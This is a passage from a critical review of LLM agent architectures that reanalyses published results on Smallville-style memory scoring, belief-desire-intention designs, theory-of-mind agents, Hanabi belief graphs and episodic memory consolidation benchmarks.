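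### Later tests of the same memory design

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scoring scheme. However, Mesa-LLM's "EpisodicMemory" class (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*) credits the 2023 design but does not score relevance, so at any given moment it returns the same entries regardless of what the agent needs to know.

Tests with objective answers have been less favourable to the Smallville design than the interviews were. In *MemBench*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini 360 factual questions about conversations of roughly 10,000 tokens. It answered 59% correctly with the Smallville design, 63% with a plain search and 74% with the full history. The gap between the Smallville design and plain search could be chance, but the full history's lead is too large for that. On questions that required a generalisation,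 such as inferring a user's tastes from favourite dishes, the three methods did about equally well. The Smallville design was partly a response to small context windows, and it has less to offer when the whole history fits in the prompt. With much longer histories, some selection is unavoidable, so how the design compares with other ways of selecting matters more. In the tests in *eMEM* (2026), a version of the design beat a simple search but lost to a more structured memory.

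*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the retrieval score, without reflection or planning, for coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. On eight tasks, the score produced no statistically clear change in the number of repeated tool calls compared with simpler rules, such as removing the oldest text first. Eight tasks are too few to rule out a benefit, and the experiment had no valid measure of whether the agents fixed the code. The score did add computation, since the agents made 285 model calls to rate the importance of their memories, on top of 198 ordinary calls.

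## Do explicit beliefs, desires and intentions help?

The characters in Smallville had plans, but the model could abandon them at any time step. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) theory is about when an agent should keep to a plan and when to give it up. Programmers built agents on the theory long before language models existed, and developers now use its vocabulary in several quite different ways.

### Intention as commitment

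The theory goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A belief is something the agent takes to be true, a desire is an outcome it would like, and an intention is a course of action it has committed to. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) explains that desires can conflict, but intentions have to be consistent with one another. For example, someone can want both to sleep until nine and to catch the 7:15 train to London, but can't sensibly intend both.

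Bratman treats intention as separate from belief and desire because thinking takes time. A person who reopened every question whenever a new fact came in would get little done. An intention settles the question, rules out conflicting options and leaves the person to work out the means.

In the early 1990s, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned these ideas into a formal logic and a design for software agents. In outline, a BDI agent repeats this cycle:

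1. Revise its beliefs to fit what it has just observed, without letting them contradict one another.
2. Generate options, given its beliefs and existing intentions.
3. Adopt an option as an intention if it is achievable and compatible with the others.
4. Execute the next step of the plan.
5. Reconsider, and drop any intention that meets a condition for dropping it.

The last step needs a rule, and Rao and Georgeff distinguished three in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. Suppose the train agent intends to buy a £52 ticket for the 7:15. Under blind commitment, it drops the intention only once it believes it has the ticket, so it keeps trying even if the train sells out. Under single-minded commitment, it also gives up if it believes the purchase is impossible. Under open-minded commitment, it gives up in either case, or if the user no longer wants to travel. The agent doesn't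 start again under any of these rules because a £51 ticket has appeared. Nowaczyk (2025) argues in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that this kind of commitment makes agents more predictable but somewhat less responsive.

Rao and Georgeff (1995) answered decision theorists and planning researchers who doubted that an agent needs all three attitudes, and others, including sociologists, who doubted that three were enough. According to the entry on *Rao and Georgeff* in an online survey of agent theories, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had defined intention in terms of beliefs and goals, whereas Rao and Georgeff made it a basic attitude of its own. In code, a separate "intention" field is worth having only if the program treats its contents differently from a goal. The main difference is the rules for keeping and dropping intentions, so a faithful BDI module needs those rules above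 all.

### A BDI interpreter with a model inside

The most conservative approach keeps a conventional BDI program and uses a language model for one narrow task. *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) describes NatBDI, in which people write the agent's plans in a restricted form of English. For example, one plan applies if the task is to get the metal pot, the agent is in the kitchen and it sees that the cupboard is closed. The plan's steps are to open the cupboard and take the pot. A plan can also contain subgoals, which the program keeps on a stack and removes as the agent achieves them.

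The language model decides whether the agent's beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions. It compares every belief b with every condition c and judges whether b entails c, so that "this room is called the kitchen" satisfies "you are in the kitchen". With B as the set of beliefs and C as the set of conditions, the rule is:

plan applies = for every c in C, there is some b in B such that b entails c

Because the model processes one pair at a time, the rule misses conditions that follow only from two beliefs together. If no plan applies, a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) chooses the action.

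Ichida and colleagues tested the agent in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, and varied the number of plans. On nine versions of a task about melting a substance, the average score rose from 0.03 with no plans to 0.14 with four, 0.36 with seven and 0.67 with thirteen. With all thirteen plans, the agent scored 0.67 using a model of 355 million parameters and 0.23 using one of 22 million.

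These gains show the value of good instructions more than that of BDI. Ichida and colleagues wrote the plans after studying worked solutions to the tasks, and they generated the navigation rules by searching for nearly optimal routes. They compared the resulting agent with the trained policy alone, not with a language model that had the same instructions in its prompt. When the stove was broken, the written plans failed and the fallback policy was too weak to compensate.

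*ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) leaves all the deliberation to Jason, an established BDI interpreter, and uses a language model to translate between English and the formal messages that Jason agents exchange. In one example, a user asks an agent called Giacomo to build a house, and Giacomo runs an auction among building companies, as its original code prescribes. Gatti and colleagues report no measurements and warn that the translations may be wrong. A mistranslated request would lead the agent to form the wrong intention even if its reasoning were sound.

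### Labelled fields in a prompt

A much simpler approach is to ask the model to write down its beliefs, desires and intentions before it acts. The result can look like a BDI agent's internal state, but the program may contain no BDI operations. *Contemporary Agent Technology* explains the difference for beliefs. Adding a fact to a traditional knowledge base changes the stored record, and the system may resolve any contradictions this creates. Adding the same fact to a prompt affects only the calls that include it, and the model's weights may still make the old answer more likely. Intentions have a similar problem, because a model that wrote "I intend to take the 7:15" in one call can write something else in the next.

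Nowaczyk suggests letting the model draft beliefs and plans while ordinary code selects which plan to adopt, checks whether its conditions still hold and limits how often the agent can replan. The labels would then correspond to real operations.

The largest of these experiments on prompts used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 games, each with $10 to split and up to five rounds of offers. They assigned each agent a greedy, fair or selfless character and used six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Before acting, agents described their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. In two comparison conditions, they used ordinary step-by-step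 reasoning or gave no reasoning.

Yadav and colleagues measured how far each agent's behaviour deviated from what they expected of a person with that character. They expected a greedy proposer to ask for at least 70% of the money, for example, so "alignment" means the same here as in Deng and colleagues' work. For opening offers, the three BDI prompts reduced the deviation by 0.12 to 0.16 compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But omitting the reasoning reduced it by 0.14, so the BDI content may have contributed nothing. The BDI prompts looked better when responders accepted offers. Describing both players' mental states reduced the deviation by 0.25, while omitting the reasoning increased it by 0.26.

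Even this result is uncertain. When Yadav and colleagues refitted their statistical models to account for dependence between games, most of the differences between reasoning methods disappeared. None of their five conditions used an ordinary prompt as long as the BDI prompts, so the extra text could explain some of the remaining differences.

The agents' labels also only partly matched their behaviour. Greedy agents chose a strategy labelled greedy in 896 of 899 opening offers, yet greedy proposers ended up with only 60–64% of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training the models to be cooperative made them carry out the strategy less aggressively. Three of the researchers checked 162 samples of the written reasoning by hand. They agreed well with each other on whether an action fitted the reasoning but poorly on whether the reasoning fitted the assigned character, which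 suggests that even people find it hard to tell whether such written reasoning is accurate.

### Inferring another speaker's mental state

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In *ToM-agent*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built an agent that keeps three guesses about the other speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions, each with a level of confidence. It uses the guess it is most confident in to predict the other speaker's next remark, then scores how similar the prediction is to the actual remark. It also predicts what the speaker would have said if the guess were wrong, compares that with the actual remark, and revises the guesses.

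The agent held conversations in which it had to comfort or persuade another simulated speaker within ten turns. These are the success rates with two older models:

| Version of the agent | Comfort, GPT-3.5 | Comfort, GPT-4 | Persuasion, GPT-3.5 | Persuasion, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theory of mind | 41% | 43% | 38% | 45% |
| One guess, no reflection | 39% | 45% | 39% | 49% |
| Guesses revised by reflection | 48% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
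| Reflection with "what if I am wrong?" | 53% | 55% | 44% | 55% |

Having the agent write down a guess about the other speaker barely changed the results. The full method beat the plain agent in all four comparisons, by 6 to 12 points, but it also made several more model calls per turn. No condition used those extra calls for something else, so the calls themselves may explain the gain. If each figure comes from 100 separate conversations, even the largest gap, 12 points, has a p-value of about 0.09.

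The measure of success is weaker still. A conversation counted as a success if the other simulated speaker decided that the agent understood its beliefs, desires and intentions, whether or not that speaker felt better or changed its mind. Yang and colleagues had human annotators check these decisions. With GPT-4 and the full method, between 26% and 56% of the positive decisions were correct (their precision).

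ToM-agent revises beliefs about somebody else, but it has no rule for forming or keeping intentions of its own. The systems differ considerably in how much of the BDI cycle they carry out:

| Operation | NatBDI | ChatBDI | Labelled fields alone | ToM-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise beliefs | Code replaces them all at each step | Jason revises them | The model writes new text | The model revises guesses about the other speaker |
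| Generate options | Code and model find plans that apply | Jason finds plans that apply | The model may list some | No separate step |
| Adopt an intention | Code adopts a plan | Jason adopts a plan | The model writes a label | None of its own |
| Keep or drop it | Code keeps the plan until it finishes or fails | Jason's rules decide | No rule | No rule |

Even the conventional programs don't follow the theory exactly. NatBDI can replace all its beliefs only because ScienceWorld describes the current state in full after each action. An agent written in AgentSpeak, the language Jason implements, can abandon a whole intention when single-minded commitment would preserve the goal.

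### Belief graphs in Hanabi

A 2026 experiment on the card game Hanabi examines separately whether a record of beliefs is accurate and whether the agent acts on it. Prompt studies usually treat these as one question. In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to build coloured piles of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and relies on a limited number of hints. A player who misunderstands a hint may play a card that doesn't fit, and three such mistakes end the game.

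*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave models a belief graph, a structured record of what each player in a cooperative card game knows about the cards and thinks the others know. It tested the models in six situations, over more than 3,000 trials. Five of the situations were easy for the models with or without the graph. In the sixth, a partner hints at a card that looks ready to play but isn't. For example, the green pile has reached 1 and the player's green card is probably a 3. The player has to work out that the partner wants them to wait for the 2.

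The graph reached the model in one of three ways. It could appear as text in the prompt, or a planner could use it to rank three possible actions, which the model then received either as advice or as the only permitted choices. These are the rates of correct answers in the difficult situation:

| Model | No graph | Graph in the prompt | Ranking as advice | Must choose from the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
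| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10% | 80% | 100% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 20% | About 20% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered correctly about 20% of the time whether the graph in its prompt was accurate, missing, out of date or wrong, but 100% of the time when it had to choose from the ranked list. They conclude that beliefs supplied only in the prompt don't affect a strong model's answers, and that a belief graph becomes essential when it restricts what the model can do.

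The first half of that conclusion doesn't hold for the other models. Flash Lite and Llama both did much better with the graph in the prompt, and Flash Lite fell to 4% when the graph was wrong, so it was clearly using the graph's contents. (The exact figure is 4.2%, which is impossible with the reported 20 trials, so that condition must have had a different number of trials.) The restriction also seems less important than the ranking, since Gemini 2.5 Flash already reached 95% when it could ignore the list.

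Llama did need the restriction once it had the ranking, because it rejected correct advice in 90% of trials. But it had answered perfectly with the graph alone, so the restriction only fixed a problem that the advice had caused. The wrong move was the third option in the example list, so a model confined to the list could still have chosen it. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the instructions presented the list.

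The evidence for a general effect is also weak in other ways. If Sun and colleagues spread their trials evenly across situations, Gemini 2.5 Flash faced the difficult one only five times with the restricted list. It answered correctly all five times, compared with four times out of twenty with the various prompts, and that difference is still unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002). When they repeated the test with Llama across all six situations, it scored 96.7% with the restriction and 86.7% without it. Those percentages would fit 29 and 26 correct answers out of 30, a gap that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.35).

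The graph's text also included the instruction "Do not play card 3", which gives away the answer, so a model could follow it without reasoning about anybody's beliefs. As a control, Sun and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a random shortlist with no explanation. The model never answered the difficult situation correctly, so a list of three options is not enough by itself. The control doesn't show that the model understood the beliefs behind the ranking, because the planner had already put the right action first.

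### Agreed conventions in full games

Complete games of Hanabi were much harder. Sun and colleagues tried several additions to the agents, including conventions, which are rules that the players share for interpreting one another's hints. Only the baseline agents received a transcript of the game so far:

| What the agents were given | Average score out of 25 | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript (baseline) | 2.8 | 12 |
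| Nothing extra | 4.2 | 18 |
| Advice on strategy | 3.2 | 5 |
| A planner's ranking of actions | 4.5 | 13 |
| Shared conventions | 6.4 | 5 |
| Shared conventions and a record of the partner's knowledge | 3.9 | 12 |

Agents with conventions scored highest, at 6.4 against 2.8 (p = 0.003), but they also played without the transcript, and removing the transcript alone raised the score to 4.2. Conventions therefore account for at most 2.2 of the 3.6 points gained. That estimate comes from five games with the best set of conventions Sun and colleagues found, and choosing the best of several small samples tends to exaggerate an effect. The games also mixed two base models. All of these scores are poor, since older programs designed for Hanabi score close to 25.

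Conventions should help, since players who have agreed on what a hint means don't need to infer it. The average fell to 3.9 in the version that also recorded the partner's knowledge, but the two versions differed in other details too.

The graph's separate effect on full games was uncertain. With Llama, the average score was 4.5 with the graph and 3.4 without it, over ten games per condition (p = 0.16), and games lasted 37 turns instead of 23. Sun and colleagues also ran a small factorial experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents scored 1.2 with neither the graph nor the planner, 0.6 with either one alone and 1.2 with both. Five games per combination are too few to establish an interaction, but these scores give no evidence that using both components was better than using neither.

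Much of the graph's value may come from keeping track of past information. The graph raised accuracy from 70% to 100% when information about discarded cards was scattered over 15 turns of history, but only from 90% to 100% when the prompt already summarised the discards. This resembles Chen and Chen's finding that an agent's predictions helped mostly by reminding it of what it had already seen. All the models in the Hanabi study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may need less help with either task.

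### A network with editable beliefs and desires

A belief in a language model's prompt is one line among many, and the model may reach the same decision without using it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents BDIBottleneck, a system with fewer ways to bypass beliefs. It is a small neural network, not a language model agent, and it predicts which of 24 places simulated pedestrians are each heading for from their movements.

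One part of the network estimates how much the pedestrian likes each place, and another estimates which places the pedestrian believes are open. The final part receives only these estimates and the current route, so information from past walks can reach it only through the desire and belief estimates. Doering and colleagues could train the network to make these estimates correctly because they wrote the simulator and knew every pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs.

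They then removed each variable in turn and retrained the network. Accuracy fell substantially without desires but changed by less than one percentage point without beliefs. Beliefs had little chance to matter in the simulation, since each pedestrian mistakenly thought at most five of the 24 places were closed, and often did not want to visit any of those.

Editing the variables was more informative than removing them. Doering and colleagues took a pedestrian's estimated desires halfway through a walk and replaced them with a preference for only one kind of place, such as somewhere to eat. The predicted probability of going to such a place rose by an average of 34 percentage points. When they changed the belief about the true destination from open to closed, the predicted probability of going there fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Only the drop for new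 pedestrians remained clear when they treated all walks by one pedestrian as a single observation.

The belief variable therefore has an effect that the removal test missed, but the effect is much weaker than it should be. Pedestrians in the simulator never set out for a place they believe is closed, so a network that had fully learned the role of belief would have cut the probability of their doing so to almost zero.

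Routing everything through beliefs and desires, as BDIBottleneck does, didn't reliably improve prediction either. Doering and colleagues trained a comparison network to estimate the same beliefs and desires but let it also use other information from past walks. In one test, with unfamiliar combinations of false beliefs and the whole route visible, BDIBottleneck was right 52% of the time and the comparison network 44%. In a later check with more training runs on the standard data, the comparison network scored 25% and BDIBottleneck 20%. BDIBottleneck's clearer advantage is that an experimenter can change one belief and see how the network's predictions change.

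Intention has the smallest role in the network, where it is just the predicted destination. Each simulated pedestrian has one goal and fixed beliefs for the whole walk, so it never has a reason to reconsider its intention. NatBDI has code for keeping the agent to a plan, but Ichida and colleagues varied the number of plans the agent had and did not vary how firmly it kept to them.

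## Does episodic memory help, and does turning it into lessons?

Several modules in the previous sections seemed to help mainly by reminding the agent of what it had already seen. Episodic memory does this explicitly, by storing records of past events and putting the relevant ones back into the prompt. Many developers also have the model turn those records into general lessons, as people are thought to do. The experimental evidence for retrieving records is much stronger than the evidence for turning them into lessons.

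### Tulving's episodes and the two learning systems

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which records what happened, when and where, from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. A traveller uses episodic memory to recall missing a connection at Doncaster one evening in March, and semantic memory to know that Doncaster is on the line from Leeds to London. Tulving and Donald Thomson later argued that people recall an event more easily in a situation like the one in which they stored it.

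Complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995, holds that the hippocampus quickly stores single episodes, while the neocortex slowly extracts general knowledge from what many of them have in common. The brain needs both because a single system that learned quickly from every event would keep overwriting what it had already learned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that the theory also makes consolidation selective. New material joins the neocortex's store when it fits an existing framework, and indiscriminate consolidation blurs memories together.

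A faithful implementation would therefore store dated records of single events, keep them apart from general knowledge, and form that knowledge gradually and selectively.

### How agents log, search and summarise

Most agent memory systems store each exchange or action with a timestamp and search these records by comparing vectors, as Smallville's did to score relevance. They also use a language model to summarise several records or revise an existing summary, which developers call consolidation.

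Suppose the train agent has logged three times when the user turned down a trip with a change. A consolidation call might replace these records with the lesson "The user prefers direct trains". The lesson is shorter than the three records and applies to new routes. But if the user was travelling with a pram each time, the lesson leaves out the reason, and the agent may overpay for direct trains when the user travels alone.

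Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *RecMem* that existing systems typically call a language model to process every new exchange. In its default setting for casual conversation, their own system consolidates only when a new exchange closely resembles at least five earlier ones, and it keeps the originals. On one set of conversations, RecMem used 193,000 tokens per conversation to build its memory, compared with 1.52 million for Mem0, another memory system. Waiting for repetition is closer to the theory than summarising everything immediately. The drawback is that an important instruction the user gives only once never reaches the higher levels of memory, though a search can still find the original.

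### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when an agent keeps revising its lessons. They used experiences that should have helped, such as correct solutions, so that they could attribute any decline to the consolidation.

Their clearest test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. They chose 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. A consolidation step then went through the set repeatedly, using the correct solutions to update a store of lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, GPT-5.4 solved only about 54% of the same puzzles with the lessons in its prompt. When the consolidation step received all 19 solutions at once, GPT-5.4 still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds.

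(In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles. Their text and chart show that this is roughly the share it still solved, so it failed on about 46%. The exact figure in the chart is 52.6%, or 10 of 19.)

The starting score of 100% exaggerates the damage. A model solves some puzzles only some of the time, so a set chosen because the model solved it will include lucky successes. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles, and the average without memory was much lower than 100%:

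| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The loss of 20 points is still large. The last column is a less fair test of the lessons, because the 33 puzzles were those the model could solve without memory. In that column, average accuracy had barely changed after one round, but the model never solved 11 of the puzzles and solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The early lessons seem to have made it more consistent, which helped on some puzzles but made it always fail on others.

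The same thing happened in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Agent Workflow Memory turns past shopping sessions into reusable routines. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 64% of the time with routines drawn from 8 sessions, but only 20% with routines drawn from 128, no better than with no memory. Deleting one routine raised the success rate, because it had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying something.

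Newer models also lost ground. In another test, a coding agent could inspect, revise and delete its own memory however it liked while working through a stream of puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Highest score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues say every model fell back to its no-memory score or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its no-memory score. The scores are also noisy. If each comes from 50 puzzles, as in their related tests, GPT-5.5 finished only five puzzles below its starting point, which could be chance. Measuring the decline from the highest of several noisy scores also makes it look steeper. The table is stronger evidence that a capable model doesn't reliably keep improving its own lessons than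 that its memory will eventually become harmful.

Prompt length doesn't seem to be the problem. When Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points.

### Choosing what to keep

To find out whether agents would do better without compulsory consolidation, Zhang and colleagues built a stream of puzzles with six known types. The agent had two stores, one for complete puzzles with their solutions and one for lessons. It could *retain* an original record, *delete* an entry, or *consolidate* several records into a lesson. They compared three conditions:

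- **Forced:** the agent had to consolidate at every step, and no original records carried over to the next.
- **Free:** the agent chose among all three actions.
- **Episodes only:** the agent could retain and delete records but could not write lessons.

Given the choice, agents quickly filled the store of original records and wrote few lessons. They were about twice as accurate as agents in the forced condition. Agents limited to episodes did at least as well as those with a free choice. When the solver received only the lessons written by an agent with a free choice, its accuracy fell to the same level as with no memory.

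Unlike the free condition, the forced one requires lessons and discards the original episodes, so this comparison alone can't show whether writing lessons is harmful when the originals remain available. The episodes-only condition does show that the gain didn't require lessons.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with all the original records, and between 58% and 85% with lessons, depending on which of four versions it used. But in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher with one kind of lesson (74%) than with all the records (66%) or no memory (68%).

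### Where the lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three errors in how models write lessons:

1. **Grouping unlike cases.** Under forced consolidation, the model often combined puzzles of different types into a single lesson. It was capable of telling them apart, since free agents eventually kept examples of all six types, but they needed 568 puzzles to get there.
2. **Dropping the conditions.** A lesson loses the details about when it applies and then interferes with similar tasks. In ALFWorld, lessons from one type of chore misled the agent on another that also required it to clean the object first.
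3. **Fitting the examples too closely.** After many puzzles of one type, the agent still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

These errors accumulate as the agent keeps updating its memory. To see which part of an update does the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and varied what the consolidation step could see or change:

| What the update could do | Accuracy |
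|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The table doesn't quite support their claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Banning both rewriting and deletion gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons as well gained another 20. Old lessons seem to do much of their harm by influencing new ones. Allowing the agent to delete lessons also helped, presumably because it removed some of the bad ones. Even the best version of the lessons scored 6.6 points below the original records, which suggests the first summary already loses something useful.

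These results don't count against complementary learning systems theory. In that theory, consolidation is slow and selective, and episodes are kept in a separate store. The forced condition rewrites at every step and discards the episodes, so the theory would, if anything, predict its failure.

### Memory systems against the whole history

If original records are so useful, an agent could put all of them in the prompt. This takes a lot of compute, and models may overlook a detail in a very long text, but it is a baseline that any memory system ought to match.

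*ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) presents a memory architecture with seven layers inspired by neuroscience. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026) describes Engram, a system that stores facts along with the periods when they were true. *MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests five existing systems on the emotional history of simulated users. Most of the results below come from LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions, each about a separate history of roughly 115,000 tokens. LoCoMo, another benchmark, has much shorter conversations of about 16,000 tokens.

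| Memory system | Test | Model that answers | Whole history | Memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZenBrain | LongMemEval-S | GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| RecMem | LongMemEval-S | GPT-4o-mini | 45.6% | 69.2% |
| RecMem | LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini | 66.2% | 76.8% |
| RecMem | LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2% | 81.1% |
| Engram | LongMemEval-S | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Best of five systems | MemEmo | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | About 42% |

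ZenBrain scored nearly as well as supplying the whole history, while using only 963 input tokens per answer instead of 105,669. That count excludes building the memory, which requires processing the whole history once. The result is also weak evidence that ideas from neuroscience help. Bering explains in a corrected version of the paper that the program he tested was a small scoring routine, not the seven-layer system. On LoCoMo, once he removed two of its mechanisms, the routine returned the same records as a plain similarity search. Two other systems, Letta and Mem0, also scored within about a point of ZenBrain on LongMemEval-S.

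Bering tested some of the borrowed mechanisms separately. In the only run of a sleep-like consolidation step on real data, the share of relevant records among the top five search results fell from 27.3% to 22.7%. He also removed 15 components one at a time in a simulation. Under a light load, 14 of the removals seemed to make almost no difference, but under a heavier load, nine of the 15 clearly lowered performance. The light load may have been too easy a test, but the simulation used simple stand-ins for the components, so it can't show that the real ones are useful.

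The large deficit in MemEmo comes mostly from one of its four equally weighted tests, in which the model must judge whether a new statement conflicts with what the user said before. GPT-4o-mini scored 91% on this test with the whole history, while MemoBase, the best memory system overall, scored 6%. That difference accounts for about 21 of the 26 points between their overall scores. The test is hard to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini scored only 27% when Liu and colleagues gave it exactly the right evidence. On ordinary questions about the user's emotional history, all five memory systems beat the whole history, scoring 60% to 70% against 58%. These systems probably find past information well but are poor at noticing when it has changed.

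Engram addresses that weakness. If a user changes employer, it keeps the old employer on record, marks it as no longer current and links it to the new one. For each question, the model receives a selection of facts, session summaries and two passages of original conversation, about 9,600 tokens in all, compared with 79,000 for the whole history. With Engram, the model correctly answered 81 questions that it missed when given the whole history, and missed 29 that it had answered correctly. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

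When Wang put Engram's facts above the complete history, the model scored 83.4%, almost the same as with Engram alone, even though all the distracting text was still in the prompt. The improvement therefore seems to come from having the facts organised, although Wang attributes it to removing distracting text. Leaving out the rest of the history saves money. Wang tested one answering model on one benchmark and ran each system once.

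Comparisons between papers are much less reliable than those within a single paper. *Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini scored 39.6% on LongMemEval when given the whole history, averaged across question types. The results in Dai and colleagues, averaged the same way, give the same model 70.9%. This 31-point difference between two versions of the same baseline is larger than most of the gains reported for memory systems, so a system can look impressive merely because it was compared with a badly run baseline.

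RecMem gives the cleanest comparison by length because Dai and colleagues used the same system and model on both benchmarks. Using the whole history scored 3 points higher than the memory system on the short conversations and more than 10 points lower on the long ones. This fits the earlier MemBench result, where the full history beat retrieval on conversations of about 10,000 tokens.

### Memory tests for a robot

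Most of these benchmarks give a single score for memory. *eMEM* describes a memory system for robots and eight tests adapted from experiments on people, each aimed at a different aspect of memory. One test is based on a well-known study of false memories, in which people who learned a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake" often remembered seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. In the adapted test, a robot tours a kitchen with a sink and a fridge and then has to say whether there was a microwave.

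The robot toured 20 simulated houses, and a language model answered questions using its memory. The table compares eMEM with a plain search by meaning and date, and with a memory stream like Smallville's:

| Test | What the robot has to do | Questions | eMEM | Plain search | Memory stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memory | Reject a likely object that was absent | 19 | 84 | 58 | 74 |
| Pattern separation | Tell two similar houses apart | 53 | 68 | 61 | 51 |
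| Pattern completion | Identify an object from a partial description | 30 | 90 | 67 | 72 |
| Source monitoring | Say which sensor reported an object | 22 | 83 | 61 | 63 |
| Context | Answer for its current location | 6 | 83 | 33 | 83 |
| Interference | Recall one house after touring another | 54 | 70 | 57 | 70 |
| Serial position | Say when in a series of tours an object appeared | 13 | 69 | 69 | 85 |
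| Retention | Recall objects after up to a simulated year | 36 | 97 | 86 | 83 |

eMEM averaged 81, the memory stream 73 and plain search 62. Some of the tests are very small, though, and eMEM's 50-point advantage over plain search in the context test comes from only six questions. The memory stream did best on serial position because it already keeps events in order.

eMEM indexes its records by place, time and source as well as by meaning, and its advantage was largest where such labels should help. Another ablation left the records alone and turned off only the part of the search that matches exact words. The score for serial position fell from 69 to 15, and source monitoring fell from 83 to 48. A search by meaning alone had trouble picking one record out of many similar ones. No version removed only the summaries, so the tests don't show how much consolidation contributed.

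The retention test gives some indirect support for summaries. eMEM eventually deletes the text of old observations and leaves only a summary to search, yet in the full set of tests, it could still recognise objects after a simulated year. However, the questions only asked whether a distinctive object had been in a room. A short summary can easily preserve that, and eMEM also keeps a separate list of objects.

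People don't score 97% after a year, and they falsely remember seeing "sleep" in a list of related words that omits it. A high score on these tests therefore means that the agent avoids typical human errors. The tests are useful for locating faults in a memory system, but passing them doesn't make the system similar to human memory.

### Records, organisation and lessons

RecMem's ablation allows a more direct comparison between original records and what a model writes about them. Dai and colleagues removed one store at a time and tested the system on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini:

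| Version of RecMem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.10% |
| Without "episodic memory" (summaries of recurring topics) | 79.94% |
| Without "semantic memory" (extracted facts) | 70.58% |
| Without "subconscious memory" (original exchanges) | 51.88% |

The store closest to Tulving's episodic memory is the one called "subconscious", which holds the dated original exchanges. Removing it lowered the score by 29 points, while removing the module labeled episodic lowered it by about one. Part of the 29-point loss follows from the design, because exchanges about topics that don't recur are stored nowhere else. The extracted facts added 10.5 points even with the originals available, so abstraction can help when it doesn't replace them.

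The summaries also helped RecMem extract facts, which the simple removal did not test. RecMem normally compares each summary with the original exchanges and extracts facts the summary left out. When Dai and colleagues had the model extract facts without summaries to check, accuracy fell from 79.94% to 74.22%. The summaries were therefore more useful for building the memory than for answering questions from it.

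Sun and colleagues found that searching extracted facts located relevant evidence more accurately than searching the original dialogue, but the facts had lost more of the words needed for the answers. Their system, TriMem, searches the facts and then follows links back to the conversations they came from. It also keeps a profile of each person. Removing either the original dialogue or the profiles lowered its scores.

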